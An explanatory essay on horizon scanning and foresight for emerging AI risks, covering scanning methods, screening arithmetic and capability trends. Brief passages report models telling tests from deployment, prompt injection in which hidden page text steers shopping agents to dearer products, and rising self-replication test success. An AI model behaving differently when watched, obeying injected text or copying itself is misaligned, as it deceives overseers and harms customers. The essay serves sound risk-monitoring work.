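# Horizon scanning and strategic foresight for emerging AI risks

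## What horizon scanning and foresight are

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that could matter later. Strategic foresight examines several possible futures in a structured way to help people make better decisions now. Both developed in corporate planning and in science and technology policy. Governments, safety institutes, insurers and regulators now apply them to artificial intelligence to look for emerging risks, which are new or changing hazards whose likelihood or severity nobody can yet estimate well.

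People often use "horizon scanning" and "foresight" interchangeably, which confuses the officials who commission the work. In *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, Cuhls (2019) tried to separate them after studying 27 scanning programmes for the European Commission. On her account, scanning finds signals and passes them on, which a small team or even software can do. Foresight is "the systematic debate of complex futures", so it needs participants, preferably the people who will have to act. It always includes scanning, though scanning is often done on its own. Cuhls thinks an automated feed of new developments is not enough for a decision maker.

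She also reserves "strategic foresight" for work that starts from a goal already set. The OECD's *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021) gives a broader definition, the "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures in order to inform decision-making". (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.) The broader sense suits AI risks better because the goal itself is often in dispute.

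### Signals, trends and scenarios

The idea of a weak signal comes from the strategy scholar Igor Ansoff, in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (Ansoff, 1975). Commentators had blamed earlier corporate crises on a lack of modern forecasting and planning systems, yet most of the firms caught out by the 1970s oil crisis had such systems. Ansoff proposed that managers fit their response to how much they know instead of waiting for solid information. He set out five states of knowledge, with weak signals near the lowest. In the first state, managers have only a sense that some threat or opportunity exists. Next they learn where it comes from, then its nature, size and timing, then which responses are open to them, and finally how things will turn out.

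A weak signal is an early, incomplete and ambiguous sign of a possible change, and *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026) describes it in much the same terms. *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006) borrows a definition that leaves out the word "possible", in which a weak signal is a barely perceptible factor of change that "will constitute a strong trend in the future". Under that wording, nobody can identify a weak signal until the trend has arrived. A scanning team could also never raise a false alarm, because anything that came to nothing would not count as a weak signal.

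A trend is a change that has kept its direction long enough to measure. Signals that persist may start a new trend or change an existing one, according to Fraunhofer ISI's *Horizon Scanning*. The standard of proof for trends is very different from that for signals. Two Dutch government planning bureaus that Cuhls studied accepted only trends with hard evidence in the scientific literature. This rule produces a defensible list but necessarily excludes weak signals.

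A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Planners use it to test a plan, not to predict the future. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) describes a simple method in which planners choose two large uncertainties, take two outcomes for each, and describe the four futures that the combinations produce. The guide's example combines whether nations are open or closed with whether the UK leads or follows in innovation. A policy that works in only one of the four futures depends on that future happening. The UK and Canadian governments have both built scenarios about AI.

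Forecasting is a separate practice that assigns a probability to a stated outcome, such as an AI system passing a particular test before the end of 2028, so that the forecast can later be checked. Scenarios don't need probabilities, and a set of them can improve a plan even if none happens. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes both. It
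has capability forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. A ministry could use the scenarios to work out what preparing for each path would involve, and the forecasts to decide how much to spend on it.

Incident monitoring records harm that has already happened. This makes its evidence firmer, but it gives no lead time (the interval between a warning and the event) for the incidents it records. Horizon scanners still read these records because one unusual case can be a weak signal of many more.

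### The working cycle

Organisations divide the work differently. Fraunhofer ISI uses three steps: scoping, scanning and sensemaking. A forum of experts advising the European Commission had four phases: gathering intelligence, sensemaking, choosing priorities and implementation. A full breakdown has eight stages.

1. Scoping: the team settles the question, the time horizon and the sources with whoever will use the answer.
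2. Collecting: people or software gather papers, patents, news, job adverts and expert opinions.
3. Screening: the team throws out duplicates, old news and anything outside the scope.
4. Interpreting: analysts ask what each surviving item could be a sign of, and what else might explain it.
5. Ranking: experts compare the candidates, usually on likelihood and severity, because nobody can follow up all of them.
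6. Exploring futures: participants work out how the top few could develop and affect one another, often with scenarios.
7. Handing over: a named decision maker receives the findings in a form that calls for a response.
8. Reviewing: the team goes back to see what it caught, what it missed and whether anyone acted.

Screening discards nearly everything a scan collects. Cuhls describes a Romanian programme, NOSEit, in which 17 master's students worked through 17,000 news items a month on a game-like platform, in rotating pairs of extractor and assessor. They validated 2 per cent, about 340 items, as weak signals and picked 30 of those, or about one in 570 of the original items, as the month's top signals. The organisers watched whether the students' choices converged and whether traits such as stubbornness swayed them, but assessors can agree and still be wrong. To check their accuracy, a team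 needs to measure precision, the share of flagged items that turned out to be real, and recall, the share of real developments that the scan picked up. The team could estimate precision by following each month's 30 top signals. Estimating recall would take far more work, because someone would have to look for developments that the scan missed, possibly among the 16,660 discarded items.

Organisations also lose signals that their scanners have found. Ansoff later named three filters, which Ilmola and Kuusi summarise. The surveillance filter consists of the methods and sources a team uses, so the team misses any signal outside them. The mentality filter operates when managers drop information that does not fit their view of the world. The power filter operates when managers neglect or delay a signal that would make them less important if it were true. Ilmola and Kuusi examined filtering inside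 a global energy company in 2004. They proposed that an open question brings in a wider variety of signals, while group discussion deepens the reasoning about each signal but narrows the range. They concluded that the objectives and the scanning method had a major effect on which signals survived. If they are right, a team should collect observations from people individually before it holds any meeting.

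Few programmes complete the cycle. Cuhls rarely found scanning combined with scenarios in her 27 cases, even though she chose them partly because they were considered successful. She also says that most practical foresight still misses parts of the four-phase model, and that no evidence links using the model to success. The case for a full cycle therefore rests on practitioners' experience and common sense about where findings get lost.

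A hypothetical example shows how a foresight cycle might handle one signal, AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. A health ministry scopes a scan of AI and mental health over five years. Its scanners collect download figures, clinical case reports and research reviews, and screen out marketing surveys. They keep a finding from Bengio and colleagues that tens of millions of people use companion apps and that a small minority of them appear lonelier and less socially active. The analysts have to ask whether the apps make people lonelier or lonely people seek out the apps. They rank the item high anyway, because one per cent of 30 million users would be 300,000 people. They explore one future in which every phone comes with a companion and another in which most users get bored with them. They then send the chief medical officer a two-page brief that sets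 out a decision, such as whether to fund a long-term study now. A year later, the team checks the newer data and whether anyone funded the study.

### Why AI makes the work hard

The general problem is older than modern AI, and the British scholar David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could still change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say which change to make. By the time the effects are clear, firms and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Horizon scanning aims to ease this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, by identifying some of the effects earlier.

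Collingridge himself had little faith in that remedy. He thought predictions of a technology's social effects were too poor to rely on, and preferred decisions that people can easily reverse when they turn out wrong. His objection is strong against scans meant to predict what will happen, but much weaker against scans meant to find where options are about to close. Those scans require far less knowledge of the future and help people make the reversible decisions Collingridge wanted. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, are the clearest example. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a developer cannot recall them after release. Developers lose most of their control over such a model on the day they release it, so a warning is much more useful the week before than the week after.

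Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem that they call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about the risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. Collingridge worried that technologies become harder to control over time. The evidence dilemma would exist even if control stayed easy, because people can be harmed before the evidence is conclusive.

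Rules based on training compute are a good example. Some governments decided which models needed extra risk management by how much computation was used to train them. Developers then made large gains by letting models compute for longer while answering, and training thresholds do not count that computation. Bengio and colleagues say that this may undermine the thresholds. The rules were reasonable given the evidence at the time, but if a scan had picked up the new technique early, officials could have added a second measure, or at least a date for reviewing the first.

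Several features of AI make such a scan difficult. Major laws take years to draft and negotiate, while the best systems improve from month to month. In the year or so between the two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably finish grew from those that take a programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour, and newer models far exceed that figure. Bengio and colleagues also report an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and they note that models increasingly distinguish a test from real deployment. Scanners in other fields do not have this problem, since a new chemical, for example, does not change its behaviour because it is being tested.

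Access to information is also uneven. Developers keep much of what they know about training data and safety problems private, and they use internal systems more capable than any available to the public. Some of the earliest signals are therefore visible only to company staff, who may have commercial reasons not to disclose them. Scanning by sector, the natural way for most ministries to divide the work, also suits AI poorly because one model can underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, and a single fault can then appear in all of them.

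### Who does it, and how practice varies

Government futures units have the longest record of horizon scanning and foresight. Singapore's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme supplies other agencies with methods, software and training. Policy Horizons Canada begins with a broad scan, then takes one theme into a longer foresight exercise with outside participants. In the UK, a futures team inside the Government Office for Science advises departments and can refer them to a list of 35 commercial suppliers when a job is too big for the team. Parliaments also use horizon scanning. EPTA's *Horizon scanning*, from the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies, describes a German service that gives its findings to a committee as short topic profiles. Other governments feed findings into a national risk register, a maintained list of risks with the assessed likelihood,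 impact and responsible owner of each.

AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models, are newer to this. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. Staff from the British, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes contributed in a personal capacity to the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an agreement on research priorities that include forecasting the effects of AI on society. The *Singapore Consensus* describes this forecasting as very challenging, and its inclusion as a research priority suggests that nobody has a settled method yet.

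The UN Environment Programme has run a worldwide scan with a federation of scientific organisations, described in the International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024). The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* gives countries a method that begins with patents, crowd forecasts and generative AI as sources. Experts then map the knock-on effects of each development in futures wheels, assess how each would change the chances of the others (cross-impact analysis), and build scenarios. Think tanks such as RAND publish studies that government teams draw on. Insurers watch for accumulation, where one cause produces many insured losses together, and regulators watch for hazards that fall within their own powers or in the gap between two regulators.

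Horizon scanning has many users, and their practice varies. Cuhls found both fully automated searches and human scouts, with scopes ranging from national programmes to a search by the electronics company Philips that covered only kitchen equipment. The larger study she drew on, Fraunhofer ISI's *Models of Horizon Scanning*, concluded that no single model fits everyone. More recently, the OECD's 2026 working paper *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* drew on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by groups ranging from government units to international initiatives. Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans* brings together 64 technology scans from the same years and helps to classify the organisations behind them.

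The two reviews are not independent, because the OECD paper used Fraunhofer's results. The OECD judges that scanners have trouble interpreting early signals and that the field needs robust standards. Without standards, one team can call something a weak signal when another calls it an established trend, and nobody can compare their hit rates. Fraunhofer collected only openly available scans, so its set of 64 excludes any that intelligence agencies and companies keep private. Both reviews cover technology in general. The OECD highlights fields including quantum technologies, advanced materials and bioengineering, while it treats AI-enabled analytics as an advance in scanning method.

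Practitioners are adopting those tools. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) describes foresight teams that use AI to help design scenarios and map systems, and lists gaps in technical skill and doubts about reliability and transparency among the barriers to using it. Software can speed up collecting and screening, but this leaves the same few people with more items to interpret, and interpretation is the step where the OECD found the problem.

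## Setting up a scan and screening the sources

Before reading anything, a scanning team has to decide whose risk it is looking for, what time span to cover, which sources to scan, how often to scan them, and what to accept as a signal. Each choice rules out some findings. For example, a consumer protection agency might want early warning of harm from AI shopping agents, programs that browse, compare and pay on a customer's behalf.

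### The first decisions

Several groups could lose money through these agents. Customers lose if the agent overpays. A bank loses if a fraudster tricks the agent and the bank has to refund the payment, and small shops lose if agents only buy from large ones. An agency that only has powers over consumer contracts might sensibly scan only for risks to customers. It should still record that it left out the banks and the shops, so that nobody later assumes it was monitoring the risks to them.

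*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of what to watch as a matter of values, and so gives AI tools only a small part in making it. The paper examines how AI could help a Brazilian public health institute to scan, and its list of things worth watching extends far beyond diseases, including ancient viruses in melting permafrost, long-distance travel, stocks of masks and public trust in medical experts. Choosing what to watch is also difficult in scans for AI risks, since much of what determines whether a model does harm lies outside the model.

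A team can also choose a narrow scope. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2026), 33 participants considered only the military use of AI to improve human performance, and ended with 12 issues. Such a narrow scope lets organisers recruit people who know the subject well, but there may be nobody looking for hazards just outside it.

How far ahead a scan looks should depend on how long a response takes. If our agency needs three years to make a new rule, a scan of the next 12 months can only find problems that are too late to regulate, although the agency could still warn the public about them. The agency probably needs a one-year scan for warnings and a five-year scan for rules.

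Asking where a harm would first show up helps in choosing sources. An AI agent that overpays would probably show up in customer complaints, disputed card payments and developers' forums well before it appeared in a journal. Patent and investment data show where companies are heading, but little about what has started to go wrong.

Infrequent scans leave less time to respond to a signal. The EU institutions run a joint scan through ESPAS, the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System, and published its first four issues in July and November 2022 and June and November 2023. With about five months between issues, a signal that appears at a random time waits an average of two and a half months to be published. That delay is tolerable for demography but much less so for AI agents. Miles and colleagues mention channels for urgent reports alongside the regular ones, which would let a team publish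 infrequently without delaying urgent findings.

The last decision is what counts as a signal. ESPAS accepts trends and issues that look marginal today but could become important for the EU. Its eighth issue listed 15, and policymakers picked the three they thought could have the most impact. An entry can be an old idea. One ESPAS card covers personal quotas for carbon and other resources, an idea that has come and gone since the late 1990s. What had changed was that technology might make such quotas cheaper to run, and organisers had tried a voluntary version for travel in the Finnish city of Lahti in 2020. A similar rule would work well for our agency. An item would qualify if something has changed, the change could plausibly hurt a customer, and the team has not already logged it.

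### Open-ended scanning and fixed questions

In an open-ended scan, contributors send in anything that looks like change. The alternative is a watch list, a fixed set of questions that the team answers in every round. For example, our agency might ask how large a payment a popular shopping agent can make without checking with the customer.

Open-ended scanning can catch a hazard that nobody thought to ask about, but it is bad at detecting slow change. If a payment limit rises gradually from £50 to £80 to £120, it isn't news in any one month, so nobody reports it. Successive rounds are also hard to compare, because a topic can disappear when the only person who cared about it leaves.

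A watch list would catch a limit that changes gradually, and even an answer of "no change" is useful. But it misses questions that nobody wrote down, and it goes out of date. For example, a list that tracked only training compute would have missed the shift to models computing for longer when they answer.

Miles and colleagues observe that scanning often concentrates on known risks, which other people already monitor, though some users also want "wild cards", unlikely developments with large effects. Most teams should look for both. I expect the open search to be neglected whenever staff are busy, so it needs protected time, perhaps a fifth of the hours. At each review, the team can turn its best open finds into standing questions and drop any question whose answer no longer matters to a decision.

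### Scanning the literature

Literature scanning begins with a query. The team collects a few papers it already knows are relevant, lists their key terms and adds synonyms. This takes some care in a young field because terminology varies. Many researchers use "prompt injection" for hiding instructions in a web page so that an AI agent obeys them, but others may write "agent hijacking" or describe the technique without naming it. To test the query, the team holds back 15 relevant papers and checks how many the search returns. If it returns 12, recall on those papers is 80 per cent. Recall on unfamiliar work is probably lower, since the team chose its terms from papers it knew.

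The next step is to choose where to search. Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, appear months ahead of journal versions, and their number is growing fast. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv, the largest preprint server, roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools, and on 1 October arXiv tightened its limits on how much each submitter may post. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short a period to judge the cap, since the total might have been higher without it.

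These papers cover every field on the server, so no AI team needs them all. Still, spending one minute on each October abstract would take about 700 hours, more than a month of full-time work for four people. Forums and code repositories add more material to screen. They often carry the earliest reports of odd model behaviour, but with the thinnest evidence. Authors can edit or delete a post, so the scanner should save a copy.

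The team should merge copies of the same item into one entry early on and keep the links, because ten copies of one story can look like a trend. Software can find revised versions of a paper by matching identifiers and titles, and lightly reworded articles by measuring how many short runs of words two texts share. Thirty news stories about one experiment are one piece of evidence. But if a second laboratory repeats the experiment, its paper is new evidence, and deleting it as a duplicate would be a serious mistake.

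The team can then group what remains. Citation clustering links papers by co-citation or bibliographic coupling. Co-citation joins two papers when later papers cite both, which works well for established subjects but can't place a paper that nobody has cited yet. Bibliographic coupling joins papers that share references, so it works on the day of publication and suits scanning better. Topic clustering uses a program to turn the text of each abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that abstracts with similar meanings lie close together. The program then groups nearby abstracts. A small group that has doubled since the last round is worth examining, even if none of its papers stands out.

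Novelty measures find the items that don't fit any cluster. A simple one measures the distance between a new abstract and the most similar older ones, and another scores how rarely earlier papers have combined the same references. Both measure how unusual a paper is, which is only loosely related to how much it matters. Nonsense scores high, and so can an old idea under a new name. A dangerous result described in ordinary language may score low. Novelty scores are therefore useful for deciding what a person reads first, but a low score is a poor reason to discard a paper.

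### The signal record

Each item that passes screening needs a standard record, or the team will be comparing one scanner's hunch with another's summary. The record below is an invented example for the consumer agency.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Hidden text on a shop's page made three shopping agents pick a dearer product in most trials |
| Source | One preprint with code, not yet replicated |
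| Date | Posted 3 November 2026, found 9 November |
| Possible harm | Customers overpay at many shops and don't notice |
| Confidence | Moderate that the trick works in tests, low that any shop uses it |
| Next check | 1 February 2027: search complaints and developers' forums for real cases |

Confidence has two parts because an experiment can be sound while its importance is unclear. The two dates let the team work out later how quickly it found the item. Teams are most likely to skip the "next check" field, but without it an ambiguous item stays on the list indefinitely because nobody confirms it or drops it.

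The EU-funded *Horizon Scan* of emerging ethical issues (SAEGE, 2026), published on 12 October 2026, offers a real comparison. SAEGE is a research project that supplies evidence to the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The funding call on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, asked for an "early alert" mechanism. CORDIS's *Guiding EU policy through ethical insight* lists the project's planned tools as social media trend analysis, web scraping and text mapping.

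The scope is wide. The keywords include mirror life, technology sovereignty, rural development and digitalisation, but not AI. The entry on mirror life, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, concerns organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that life on Earth uses. Immune systems might fail to recognise these organisms. The entry opens with five labelled fields, which give the ethical stakes (possible widespread and permanent damage to people and ecosystems), the type of trend (technological), the policy stakeholders (those working on research, science and health), who or what could be affected (humans and other living things), and the timeframe ("long-term").

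These fields help an official decide whether the issue is their responsibility, and a field for policy stakeholders would improve the agency's record too. They are less useful to whoever has to follow the issue, because none of the five gives a level of confidence or a next check. The text below them could supply the next check, since it describes a progression from mirror molecules in medicines, through mirror genomes and ribosomes (the machinery that builds proteins in cells), to whole organisms. A scanner could turn each stage into a yearly question, such as whether any laboratory has yet made a working mirror ribosome, so that the team could track an issue labelled "long-term".

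### The arithmetic of screening

Most of what a scanner reads is irrelevant, which greatly affects how good a screen needs to be. Suppose a search returns 2,000 items, of which 20 matter. A reader catches 80 per cent of the items that matter and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest (the false-alarm rate). The reader flags 16 relevant items and 99 irrelevant ones (5 per cent of 1,980). Precision, the share of flagged items that matter, is 16 out of 115, or about 14 per cent.

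This reader is fairly good. Precision is low because irrelevant items outnumber real ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of them is still a lot of items. If *p* is the share of items that matter, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If the pile doubles to 4,000 items and still contains only 20 that matter, the formula gives 199 false alarms for the same reader, and precision falls to about 7 per cent. The reader would have to halve the false-alarm rate to get back to 14 per cent.

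The usual remedy is a second screen. Suppose another reader with the same rates checks the 115 flagged items and makes errors independently of the first. On average, 12.8 of the 20 real items and about 5 false ones remain, so precision rises to about 72 per cent but recall falls to 64 per cent. Alternatively, both readers could screen the full pile, and the team could keep anything that either of them flagged. Recall then rises to 96 per cent and precision drops to 9 per cent.

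| Arrangement | Real items kept | False items kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 16 | 99 | 14% | 80% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 12.8 | 5 | 72% | 64% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 19.2 | 193 | 9% | 96% |
| Both must flag, shared errors | 15.2 | 49.5 | 23% | 76% |

The last row is more realistic. It assumes that the second reader passes 95 per cent of the real items that the first reader passed, and half of the first reader's false alarms. Over the whole pile, the second reader can still have 80 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, so the readers' individual scores wouldn't show that they tend to make the same mistakes. Yet keeping only the items that both pass gives a precision of just 23 per cent. Keeping anything that either reader flagged raises recall only to 84 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for independent readers.

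Two readers often make the same screening errors because they have the same training, follow the same guidance and read the same abstract. Both may then overrate a source with an exciting title or overlook one with a dull title. The second reader may also see the first one's verdict. Replacing one person with a language model may help, but two language models have probably learned from much of the same text, and two prompts to the same model are even less independent. High agreement between screeners can therefore reflect shared errors. To make screeners more independent, a team can hide the earlier verdict and pair people from different professions, or pair a person with a program that analyses citations instead of text.

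Which rule to use depends on how much harm a missed item could do. For severe harms I would start with the lenient rule, since going through 212 items takes a few days and nobody will go back for the seven that the strict rule loses. Checking the discards is difficult because so few of them matter. After one reader's pass, four of the 1,885 rejected items are relevant. If the team rereads a random 200, it has nearly a two-in-three chance of finding none of the four, and could easily conclude that it had missed nothing. A quicker check is to add known examples to the pile before screening and see whether they are kept.

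### What AI tools add

Software is the obvious way to handle all this reading. In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners from 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 60 per cent of those users, or about four in ten of all respondents, applied it to horizon scanning. Trend analysis and clustering was the most common use, at 69 per cent of users. About half of the respondents relied on off-the-shelf tools, 12 per cent on customised ones and 32 per cent on a mixture.

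Saving time was the benefit users named most often (39 per cent), followed by handling large datasets (17 per cent), generating ideas (12 per cent) and developing scenarios (10 per cent). At the simplest level of use, where most practitioners are, work is only 10 to 15 per cent faster, according to the white paper. That is a small gain when preprint submissions have doubled in two years.

The most common worry, at 30 per cent, was the quality and trustworthiness of the output. Another 12 per cent concerned hidden sources and reasoning, which leave practitioners to check everything by hand. Bias came up in 10 per cent, because the tools draw heavily on English-language, Western and historical material. A scanner who relies on them could miss a harm first reported in Hindi or Portuguese. Respondents also raised data security, over-reliance and the difficulty of writing good prompts. Only 27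 per cent of users said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for this work. The World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* reports that several practitioners feared losing their own ability to spot patterns.

Skills are uneven too, with 93 per cent of private-sector respondents saying they had the relevant skills, against 53 per cent in the public sector. Confidentiality rules can also keep public-sector internal documents out of AI tools. Among people who had used AI for foresight, 43 per cent called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16 per cent of those who hadn't. The white paper takes this to mean that experience raises people's opinion of the tools, which is possible, but people who expected little from AI were also less likely to try it. All of these figures are impressions from members of three foresight networks,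 and they don't show whether AI improved recall or precision.

Some respondents made a more basic objection, that AI systems learn from existing knowledge and so struggle to find the unlikely and unfamiliar signals that foresight needs. Miles and colleagues give a small example from April 2024, when they asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot about types of weak signal that could warn of disease outbreaks. It listed symptom monitoring, social media trends, environmental changes and unusual animal behaviour, all familiar to anyone in public health. When they then asked about signals that a disease would spread beyond the first outbreak, it gave a practically identical answer.

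That is one exchange with a system long out of date, so it is weak evidence about current models. It also tests recall, which is only one way to use a model in a scan. A model that reads this week's preprints can flag a result that did not exist when it was trained. The objection is stronger when a scanner asks a chatbot to name emerging risks without supplying any documents. Even then, some practitioners find it useful for inventing extreme cases and looking for blind spots in their own lists, and Miles and colleagues suggest rewording the question or asking the model to answer as a particular kind of observer would.

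A team can test in an afternoon whether its chatbot suggests new signals. The team asks for ten signals in each of ten differently worded prompts, then removes duplicates and anything already in its records. If only three of the 100 suggestions remain, the model is mostly repeating familiar material. Each of those three still needs a source before the team records it, because chatbots sometimes make things up, and an invented signal can look very novel.

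## Reading trends in capability, patents, investment, hiring and procurement

A scanner can also track changes in data that others already collect, such as test results, chip sales, patents and public contracts. These figures help detect slow changes that open-ended scanning tends to miss. They vary widely in how early they change and how closely they relate to harm.

| Data | What it measures | Usual lag | What it could reveal | How it misleads |
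|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Tasks a model completes under test conditions | Weeks to months after release | A dangerous skill coming within reach | Test tasks are tidier than real ones |
| Chip sales | Computing power sold | One or two quarters | How many copies of a capable model could run | Totals don't show who uses the chips |
| Patents | Inventions that applicants want to protect | 18 months after filing | An intended use, often in detail | Many never become products |
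| Venture funding | Investors' hopes of profit | Weeks to months | A product about to reach many more people | One huge deal can create a trend |
| Job adverts | Skills an employer wants | Days to weeks | A plan, before the product launches | Employers repost adverts and leave jobs unfilled |
| Procurement notices | What public bodies buy | Days to months | State use of a particular system | Secret, small and free purchases are missing |

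### Capability tests

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers pay professionals to attempt most of the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. They give each model six attempts at every task, then fit a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the model's chance of success is

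*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

That 50 per cent success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A scanner worried about one particular task, such as breaking into a type of server, therefore needs a test of that task. The reliability that matters also depends on the hazard. An attacker who can easily retry might accept 50 per cent, but a hospital would not.

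*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Progress was less impressive on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

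Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar limit when it looked for acceleration across several measures. The three that had sped up mostly covered programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The trend is therefore more relevant to hacking, where the attacker soon knows whether an attempt worked, than to a long fraud that depends on reading people well.

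The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers dangerous skills more directly. The institute had tested more than 30 systems since November 2023. In early 2023 the best models could complete cyber tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes, and by mid-2025 they could complete ones that take over an hour. The institute estimates that this task length doubles about every eight months and calls that figure an upper bound, so the true pace may be faster. Models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5 per cent in late 2023 to over 40 per cent by mid-2025.

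Two other results relate more directly to hazards. People without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Success on tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The institute had seen no evidence of models trying this spontaneously, so the trend concerns what they could do if prompted. The institute also warns against treating the report as a forecast.

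According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies until the report came out, so outsiders received them late. METR is quicker, but a full test still takes at least one or two weeks, and it skips some models. In May 2026 it listed three recent models without an estimate. Its public trend also leaves out models that developers have not released.

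It is harder to tell how test results relate to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap could come from staff giving the models jobs that nobody could finish, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested on Epoch AI's real tasks met its standard for an employee. METR says its own tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. A scanner can use the trend to see that models are improving quickly, but should be much more careful about using it to decide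 which jobs the models can take over.

### Extending the curve

If something doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. Starting from 27-hour tasks, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives 27 × 2^(12/3.6), or about 270 hours, after a year. A doubling time of five months gives about 140 hours. At 40 hours a week, these are nearly seven weeks and about three and a half weeks of one person's work. After two years, the figures are about 2,700 and 750 hours.

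A doubling time of five months is plausible. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours on METR's earlier tasks. An increase from five to 27 hours in a year implies a doubling time of nearly five months, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

Fits to different periods give an even wider range. METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025.

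| Fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 27 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 98 hours |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times | 106 hours |
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times | 176 hours |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10.1 times | 272 hours |

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version. Even a 10 per cent error either way on a doubling time of 3.6 months, however, would change a projection of 270 hours to anything from 220 to 350. The horizons themselves were less robust, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

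In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian estimated how difficult tasks are for AI instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about two minutes and those that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in time horizons during the years when models were moving through the two-to-30-minute range may have needed little extra ability.

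On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

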